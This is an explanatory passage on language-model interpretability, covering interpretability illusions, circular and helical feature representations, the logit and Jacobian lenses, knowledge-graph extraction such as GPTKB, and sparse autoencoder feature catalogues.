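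A model that predicts the next token needs its activation at "the" to help predict "moon" in one text and "defendant" in another. A map of the embedding table therefore shows the vectors the model starts with, and the neighbours of "bank" on that map are weak evidence of how the model processes "bank" in a letter about a loan.

### A direction whose meaning depends on the texts

To study activations in context, somebody also has to choose the texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how much that choice matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took the sentences that most strongly activated a single number in BERT's last layer, neuron 221. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described events. In novels, they were about people taking things out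 of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron the wrong name.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across the four text collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also both found one in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions, though there was no reason to think those directions were meaningful.

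Most of this comes from where BERT places sentences in the space. It puts similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the farthest sentences in each collection come from a different neighbourhood. Annotator error may add to the effect.

Some directions keep a meaning across more than one collection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked how often a token became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. They found this for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single collection, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the question-answering passages from Wikipedia. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets. A list of top examples shows which texts lie furthest along a direction in one collection, but not what the direction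 means elsewhere or whether the model uses it.

### Asking GPT-J about the gaps between tokens

Most of the embedding space contains no tokens. In the blog post *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), mwatkins explored these gaps in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. He replaced a word's embedding with an arbitrary vector in a prompt of the form "A typical definition of … would be" and had the model complete the sentence.

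The definitions varied with the vector's distance from the average of all token embeddings, but a few odd topics recurred at different distances, such as holes, small flat yellowish-white things, and people who are not members of the British royal family. *Mapping the semantic void II* follows lines between pairs of tokens, and *Mapping the semantic void III* tracks how definitions decay as random steps move away from an embedding. The follow-up *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* reports many of the same outputs from fifteen other open models in four families but does not explain them.

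GPT-J gives the definition "A person who is a member of a group" even when there is nothing between the quotation marks, so at least some of the recurring topics may come from the prompt and not from the vector. This is a reason not to treat the definitions as labels for regions of the space. The model also never receives such vectors in normal use, and a language model will continue any input with something. The experiments show a strange regularity in how these models respond to unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show that the points between "cat" and "dog" stand for anything in between.

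### Circles of weekdays and a helix of numbers

To connect geometry with computation, researchers have to change a vector's position and predict how the output will change. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this with days of the week in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Mistral 7B, used existing ones for GPT-2, and grouped features that pointed in similar directions. In both models, one group placed the seven days around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

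They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle doesn't show that the model can use it.

For the two models that could do the task, the team found the circle in the activation at the day's name. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, to map each activation to a point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. They then moved this point to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. The position on the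 circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the day that later layers use.

How do later layers use it? Going forward two days could mean turning the circle by two sevenths, and small networks trained only on such sums do work in this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a similar mechanism for ordinary addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times this list:

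a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows with the number and the others trace circles, so the shape is a generalised helix. On the circle with T = 10, a number's angle gives its last digit. The number 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 2, the last digit of 27 + 35 = 62.

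To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted helix for the right one. They compared this with inserting the real activation, an approximation using the same number of principal components (PCA), and a polynomial curve. For each method, they recorded how much the score of the right answer rose at the best layer.

| Task | Real activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
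|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For addition and subtraction, the helix captures most of what the model uses. For the other two tasks, PCA does better, and the activations probably contain structure that the helix misses.

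When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent the numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. An attribution graph may not show such a helix as one object, because it splits activations into separate features.

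In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition, not by rotating around a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from month questions into plain sums produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if 114 is accepted when the prediction is 14. The answer forms at layer 18, but a circle of months appears at that position only from about layer 22.

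This is consistent with the earlier intervention, because moving August to another place on the circle changes the input to the sum, whatever method the model uses to add. But the two accounts predict different errors. If the model moves around a circle, passing December should be no harder than any other step, whereas if it adds first, it must also convert the total back to a month whenever the sum exceeds 12. Feucht and colleagues found most of the errors in cases where the sum exceeded 12. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, copying the activation into a plain sum revealed the right total 63% of the time.

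### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday on the circle and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In such studies, researchers draw the ring as a smooth curve through seven average activations, so only those seven points come directly from the model.

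Clock times moved a day's activation along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When the team then pushed the activation halfway to the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the ring.

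Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gap between them either. As prompts made the day less certain, activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. When the researchers moved an activation around the circle at layer 2, the effect on later layers was small near each day and large between days, as if the model had seven separate states. Gupta and colleagues caution that such sensitivity is not yet a proven sign of separate states. They also note that days are a naturally discrete concept; colours might behave differently.

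### Can an intervention mislead too?

All these experiments involve changing part of an activation and observing the output. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this method can itself create an illusion.

A tiny network that outputs its input x illustrates the problem. Its hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third number affects the output, because the first is multiplied by zero and the second is always zero.

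Running the network on 1 and on 5 gives (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction between the first two numbers stores x, and copies the position along it from the second run into the first. This adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher predicted, even though the network never uses that direction to pass on x. The output changes because copying along the diagonal turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second, which affects the output but is normally 0. Copying either number alone would have left the output at 1.

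In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that the examples are valuable but reject the conclusion. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

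The dispute matters most for methods that search for a direction by its effect on the output, because the search may find a route that the model does not normally use. Feucht and colleagues used one such method, distributed alignment search, for part of their work. A direction has better support if it also works on a task that was not used to choose it. Feucht and colleagues found that probes fitted only to plain sums could steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the change had to be ten times as strong as the original signal. Engels and colleagues fitted their circle to the names of the days instead of the output, which reduces the risk of finding an unused route but does not remove it.

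### From directions to words

The methods so far require a guess about what to look for, such as weekdays or numbers. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 and PatchLens uses, doesn't require one. It applies the unembedding matrix to every layer, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. This assumption holds fairly well near the end of the model but fails in earlier layers. Its successor, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer.

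Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive the correction from the model itself. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a question about small changes. If one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t rises slightly, how much does each number in the last layer change, at that position and at later ones? The answers form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The team averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and then reads an activation h as

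softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. With J_ℓ set to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens. The top tokens are words that the activation would, on average over many texts, make the model more likely to produce now or later. No second network takes part, though people choose the 1,000 prompts.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's "spider" component with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts like this, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept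 worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap works only because the "ant" direction already contains some "6".

In another test, the same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the change raised that to 101. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original concept, especially with number words.

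The lens also leaves a great deal out. A small set of J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in an activation. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task, but only some of the tasks depended on it. A user therefore can't assume that a word in the display influenced the output, and processes that the display doesn't show may have influenced it.

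Other gaps come from the method. The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or there is nothing to read. They also can't make sense of some lists from later layers. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences instead, but they take more compute and their descriptions are more likely to include made-up details.

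The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public, but outsiders can try the lens on open models. The website Neuronpedia hosts readouts for some of them, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

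## What does a network of the model's associations show?

Outsiders can build an association graph even for a closed model such as GPT-5, because it needs only the model's answers, not the activations used by the probes and lenses in the last section. The maker gives the model each cue, such as a common word or the name of a city, many times. A program tidies the answers, so that "Honey" and "honey" count as one, and links a cue to an answer only if that answer came up often enough. Users can then look up a word, see its neighbours and click on one to see its neighbours in turn.

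### What one link is worth

In an invented example, someone asks a model 20 times for the first word it associates with "bee". Nine answers are "honey", so the link from "bee" to "honey" gets a weight of 9/20 = 0.45. Another 20 answers would probably give a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures how different:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.11

The person then changes the prompt to "Name one thing that has to do with a bee", and only 3 of 20 answers are "honey". The weight falls to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.08. The drop of 0.30 is just over twice its standard error of 0.14, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, though 20 answers per prompt are too few to be sure. In a graph that leaves out links below 0.20, "honey" is a neighbour of "bee" only under the first wording. Pooling all 40 answers gives a weight of 0.30, which doesn't match the weight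 for either prompt.

More samples would make both figures more precise, but the difference between them would remain. With 100 answers, the standard error of the first figure falls to 0.05. If the model is open, the graph's maker can read the probability of "honey" directly from the softmax instead of sampling, but that probability also applies to only one wording of the prompt. At a temperature near zero, the model gives its top answer almost every time, so the link from "bee" to "honey" would rise to about 1 and the weaker links from "bee" would disappear.

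### Free associations from three models

In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), Abramski, Improta and colleagues gave three language models about 12,000 cues that psychologists had already given to people. They asked each model 100 times per cue for the first three words it associated with that cue, which produced over three million answers per model. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which reuses the data, lists the models as Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

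Some answers came from the prompt rather than the cue. Mistral often replied "input" or "output", which appear in the instructions. The team could not filter these out reliably, because "input" is a sensible reply to "feedback" but not to "monkey".

To draw the networks, the researchers turned plurals into singulars, counted how often each answer followed each cue, and dropped links that occurred only once and words missing from the dictionary database WordNet. They also merged the links in each direction between two words into one line, keeping the larger count. If "dog" leads to "cat" 20 times and "cat" leads to "dog" 25 times, the line has a weight of 25. It would look the same if "dog" never led to "cat", so a user can't tell whether an association runs one way or both.

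Free associations have no right answers, so the natural comparison is with people. The table's second row counts only links between words that occur in both networks. The last two rows measure how much more strongly the network connects adjectives such as "gentle" or "forceful" to the stereotypical gender than to the other, where zero would mean no stereotype.

| | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
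|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Human links missing from the model's network | – | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| Stereotype, "female" adjectives | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Stereotype, "male" adjectives | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

Haiku's small vocabulary is partly a result of the study's design, because one model answered 100 times in place of 100 people with different lives, and a model that strongly favours a few answers will keep repeating them. The stereotype figures are more informative because they differ between models in ways nobody could have guessed from the human data. Llama 3's network shows hardly any stereotyping for "female" adjectives but as much as the human network for "male" ones.

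Abramski and colleagues calculated these figures by placing a signal on a word such as "woman", letting it spread along the links in proportion to their weights, and measuring how much reached the adjective. They first checked the method on 50 words from a psychology experiment in which people recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "doctrine". The signal also reached "nurse" more strongly from "doctor", and the models' networks matched people's reaction times about as well as the human network did. This shows that the networks contain sensible associations. But the researchers simulated this spread on the finished graph, so the check is no evidence that anything similar happens inside Llama.

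### Crawling a model for facts

Other projects collect facts as triples, such as (Alan Turing, educated at, King's College). The third item becomes the subject of the next prompt, so the graph grows from a single seed.

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) built an early version of such a network by questioning GPT-3 about 140 seed entities. For each entity, a program asked which relations apply, such as place of birth or employer, and then asked for the answers. It reworded both the names and the relations, and kept an answer only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. It also showed GPT-3 examples of questions the model had previously got wrong, with "Don't know" as the right reply.

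On 100 test seeds, 83.3% of the facts one step from the seed were correct, compared with 54.6% without the rewording and the "Don't know" examples. At two steps, 82.0% were correct with them and 43.4% without them. The model was the same throughout, so a graph's error rate depends on the crawling procedure as well as the model.

GPTKB is a much larger project of the same kind, now in its third version. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) started its crawl from the engineer Vannevar Bush and reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with a stronger model, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) rebuilt the method. The accuracy figures below come from a language model that compared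 sampled triples with web search results.

| Version | Model questioned | Triples | Entities | Cost | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31%, plus 61% plausible |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 92.8% |

The last increase is smaller than it looks, because the judging model could read the short description that version 2.0 includes for every entity. Without the descriptions, it rated only 80.0% of the triples as true, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with 75.5%.

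The descriptions were added because older versions identified entities only by name. Those versions merged Munich the city with *Munich* the film, and split one region of France into "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region". In version 2.0, GPT-5.1 supplies the facts and the descriptions. For each name in an answer, an embedding model finds the five most similar entities already in the graph, and GPT-5-mini decides whether the name refers to one of them or to a new entity. In samples of 100, it was right in 98 cases when it merged identical names and in 91 when it merged different ones. This step reduces the number of Eurozone members in the graph from 365 to 30, though the true number is 21.

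Users can check these decisions on the website presented in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). Its page for New York City lists the city's other names, and clicking on "The Big Apple" shows the prompt that led to the merger. The site gives no evidence for the facts themselves.

The prompt also affects the shape of the graph. In the first GPTKB, about 860,000 entities have exactly 10 triples and 66,000 have exactly 50. The prompt, reprinted in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025), told the model that there might be 50 to 100 or more facts about very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 about others. The number of links on a node may therefore reflect these instructions rather than how much the model knows.

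Giordano and Razniewski also tested whether repeating a crawl gives the same graph. They crawled GPT-4.1-mini ten times on ancient Babylon, with identical settings and a temperature of zero. Each run found about 1,700 entities, but two runs shared only a third of the names found in either. When near-synonyms counted as matches, 58% of one run's entities had a counterpart in another. Eight of the ten runs had no facts about the Celestial Bull, and the other two had the same seven facts. Often an entity was missing because the crawl had never reached the entity that leads to it. Famous entities were more stable than obscure ones. Keeping only triples that appear in at least three of ten runs gives a steadier graph.

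*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a free web tool that has let users run such crawls themselves since November 2026. Users choose the model, topic, seed and language, then watch the graph grow. A crawl should stop when it runs out of new names, but a bad one fills the log with near-duplicates and never stops. A slider controls how readily the tool merges names. On the cautious setting, a crawl about Babylon had 1,104 entities instead of the usual 662 from the same model. Moving the slider quickly shows users that the number of nodes depends partly on their settings.

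### Stereotypes, errors and gaps

One query on a large graph can replace thousands of prompts, which makes skews easy to find. For example, GPTKB 2.0 contains 86,000 people from the United States and 1,000 from China, according to Hu and colleagues. The cause of a skew is harder to identify, because the counts also depend on which parts of the graph the crawl reached and what the model mentioned.

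In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) counted 196,000 statements in version 1.5 that somebody is female and 168,000 that somebody is male. They take this as a sign that GPT-4.1 has knowledge of more women than men. However, only about 22% of the entries for people mention gender at all, and among politicians the "female" statements outnumber the "male" ones by three to one. It seems more likely that the model mentions gender more often when a politician is a woman, which is itself a bias. In version 2.0, men outnumber women by about two to one. The model and the method both changed between the versions, so the reversal can't be attributed to either one.

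The graph's errors also have more than one source. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32, the subject was real but the answer was wrong, usually a near miss, such as a politician assigned to the right state but the wrong district. Nine had a strange relation, probably because the clean-up program had merged two relations that only looked alike. The program also merged "founder" with "founder of", so the graph appears to list some companies as the founders of people.

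Version 1.5 also has a page that shows two models' facts about the same entity side by side. For the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, a GPT model gave 40 facts and a Llama model gave 14. Hu and colleagues note that both models got his birth date wrong.

*KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) lets users compare prompts by writing a sentence with a blank, such as "The [subject] ate the _", and a list of subjects to insert. It shows the most probable words for the blank in each version as a heat map, as parallel lists with lines between shared words, and as a scatter plot in which words lie closest to the prompts that make them most probable. Colours group the words by meaning, based on WordNet. The tool works with BERT and related models and reads their probabilities directly, so there is no sampling error.

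Six language researchers explored the tool freely. One found that the models predicted singular and plural foods correctly but had both cows and wolves eating meat, and concluded that the models weren't really using the syntax. Another tried "A [subject] a day keeps the _ away". The models predicted words such as "gospel" and "god" for apples and bananas, but "demons" and "plagues" for durians. This participant suspected that the models had been trained on too few texts about durians, which is reasonable, but the session did not test it. A third warned that the scatter plot makes chance patterns stand out. Coscia and Endert collected the participants' opinions and discoveries but did not check whether they could predict the models' answers to new prompts.

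Even when a map shows a model's own sentences, its layout can come from another source. In *Visual Comparison of Text Sequences Generated by Large Language Models*, Sevastjanova, Vogelbacher and colleagues draw each sampled sentence as a path across a map of words. UMAP places the words using vectors from ConceptNet, a separate collection of general knowledge, and the cluster names come from the dictionary BabelNet. They argue that any distortion will affect both prompts being compared and so become obvious. This holds when the two prompts lead to the same words. But if UMAP has placed two unrelated words next to each other and each prompt leads to one of them, the paths will look alike, with no warning to the user.

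### Does the model hold this graph and walk along it?

Hu and colleagues call GPTKB 2.0 an "epistemic twin" of GPT-5.1, but say it only approximates the model's factual beliefs. A user clicking through it could easily come to think that the model contains this graph and answers questions by moving from node to node.

A model's answers alone can't show that it stores a graph of associations. Someone who uses a pocket calculator to find every product up to 12 × 12 can draw a graph with 144 links, but the calculator stores none of them and computes each product when the keys are pressed. An association graph likewise records what a model does in response to certain prompts. Researchers have, however, tested several predictions that follow from the idea that the model stores the graph.

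A stored link should stay the same when the prompt is reworded, but in older models it often didn't. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* that BERT gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a question only about 60% of the time. Coscia and Endert saw SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, switch from "recommended" to "not" when they rephrased a medical sentence. More recently, Giordano and Razniewski ran their Babylon crawl on GPT-4.1-mini in ten languages. Only 22% of the entities had a close match in another language, compared with 58% between repeated English runs, though three of the ten crawls never finished, which inflated the difference.

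A link missing from an extracted graph is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the model may contain the link even if some prompts don't elicit it. This is why Giordano and colleagues call such a graph a lower bound on what the model knows.

A model may be able to get from one node to another but not back, even though a line between them suggests that it can do both. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that models trained on invented facts of the form "A is B" could not answer questions that started from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

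Later work has narrowed this finding. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can often use a fact in reverse when the question mentions both A and B, as a multiple-choice question does. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found that models handle reversals much better when the fact is in the prompt than when they have learned it through extra training. Adding the reversed statements to the training data also helps.

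GPT-4.1 still had the problem. In version 1.5 of GPTKB, only 16% of marriages appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues asked the model directly for 100 of the missing reverse links. It named the right spouse in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and named the wrong person in the rest. These cases had already failed once, and many of the spouses are probably obscure, so 9% is not the model's general success rate. But the result shows that most of these gaps did not arise by chance during the crawl. A graph with one-way arrows could represent such reversal failures, but a network of two-way lines, like the one in LLM World of Words, cannot.

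Changing one link in a graph changes every route that runs through it, but editing one fact in a language model often leaves related facts unchanged. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues replaced single facts by altering models' weights, then asked about the consequences. If an edit gives a man a new father, for example, his siblings should change too. The edited models often gave the new fact but not what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang, Sun and colleagues, found that many edits had not changed even the fact itself. When the edited models had to answer questions freely, they gave the new answer in 38.5% of cases, compared with about 96% in earlier tests, which had fed them parts of the correct answer.

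Models sometimes pass through an intermediate concept, as in the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, or in a well-known trace from Dallas through Texas to Austin. But these steps are activations during one run, and they don't show that the model stores the facts connecting these concepts as links.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models recall single facts. They blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and recorded when the right answer became less likely. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the MLPs in the early layers first add many attributes of Beats Music to the activation at its last token, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Information about "owned by" moves to the end of the prompt, where attention heads in later layers pick out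 "Apple" from the collected attributes. These models therefore collect many attributes before selecting one, unlike a walk along a graph, which would choose the "owned by" link first and follow it to a single neighbour.

The selection may not happen in one place either. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads raise the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scores highest because both groups raise its score, so no single component has to contain the link from the Colosseum to Italy.

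Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model stores a fact. It adds noise to the subject's embedding so that the model loses the answer, then restores one activation at a time to see which brings the answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the layers that tracing picks out in GPT-J with the layers where edits work best. The tracing result for a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Tracing may still find the right place, since an edit in one layer could override a fact stored in another. But successfully editing a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, and a user who sees a link in an association graph has no reason to expect a single matching connection inside the model.

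## What does a browsable catalogue of internal features show?

An association graph contains only a model's answers. Researchers build a feature catalogue from the model's activations, usually with a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A catalogue of the model's own neurons would need no second network, but most researchers gave up on trying to interpret neurons several years ago. In October 2026, a researcher whose work had helped discourage them argued that giving up was a mistake.

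### Why neurons looked unreadable

A neuron in a transformer is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, just after the function g. Ideally, each neuron would respond to one concept, but many respond to several that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Early attempts to interpret the neurons of language models went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire recalls two from 2023. When Anthropic studied a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

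The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. It holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose a model has only two neurons but has to keep track of three topics: bread, the moon and court cases. It can point them in three directions, 120 degrees apart:

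bread = (1, 0), moon = (−0.5, 0.87), court = (−0.5, −0.87)

In a text about bread, the activation is (1, 0). A later layer can detect each topic by taking the dot product of the activation with that topic's direction, which gives 1 for bread and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative results to zero then leaves only bread. If a text is about both bread and the moon, each gives 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works best when topics rarely occur together. But the first neuron changes with all three topics, so anyone who studies it alone will see a mix of them.

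### A dictionary with three entries

If this account is right, a person who wants to read the model has to find the directions first. An SAE learns them from a large sample of activations. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give its two equations:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder, which turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths. The function f is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder computes an approximation of x from z. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the two b terms are learned constants. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers in its residual stream, and the SAEs that Li and colleagues use for it have 16,384 features per layer.

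With more features than dimensions, there are many ways to rebuild the same activation. Training therefore includes a rule that makes z sparse, so that nearly all its entries are zero. One version adds a penalty for the total strength of the features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Another version directly limits how many entries can be above zero.

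In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and a dictionary has three features: "duck" with direction (1, 0), "yellow" with direction (0, 1), and "rubber duck" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero, and only the strongest feature may stay active. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 for "duck", 4 for "yellow" and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for "rubber duck". It keeps only the 5, and the decoder reproduces the activation exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

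"Duck" at 3 and "yellow" at 4 would also have reproduced the activation perfectly. Under the penalty version of the rule, that description adds 7λ to the loss and "rubber duck" alone adds 5λ, so training favours "rubber duck". The sparsity rule therefore determines whether the catalogue lists the same activation under one concept or two.

For the activation (3, 1), the strengths are 3, 1 and 2.6. The encoder keeps only "duck", so the decoder returns (3, 0) and the small amount of yellow is lost. Real SAEs lose information too, and whatever they fail to rebuild has no page in the catalogue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's copies typically makes a model as poor at predicting tokens as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher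 at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that the damage is difficult to convert into computing power.

### The page for one feature

Neuronpedia is a website where users can search 50 million features and other vectors. It holds more than five terabytes of data on about 40 models, from GPT-2 to versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All of these models have published weights, so the catalogue doesn't include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

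A typical feature page has these parts:

| Part of the page | How it works | What it depends on besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | A program runs a collection of texts through the model and the SAE and shows where the feature was strongest | The SAE and the choice of texts |
| Promoted tokens | The model's unembedding matrix converts the feature's direction into token scores | The SAE |
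| Label | A language model reads the top texts and describes what they have in common | The SAE, the texts and the labeller |
| Live test | The user enters a text and sees the feature's strength at each token | The SAE and the user's text |
| Steering | The site adds the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes | The SAE, and the strength and prompt that the user picks |

For the Gemma 2 features in ConceptViz, the texts were 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels. The promoted tokens are effectively a logit lens on the feature, so they leave out anything that later layers do with it. The top texts can suggest different meanings depending on the collection they come from, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with neuron 221 in BERT. The live test and steering are more useful for checking an idea, because the user can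 try texts that the labeller never saw.

Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search. One compares the user's words with the features' labels, so it will miss a feature with a bad label. The other runs a text through a model and lists the features that respond most strongly, whatever their labels.

### Looking for plants and superheroes

Li and colleagues built ConceptViz for researchers who want to find features for a particular concept. The three phases of its workflow are identification, interpretation and validation.

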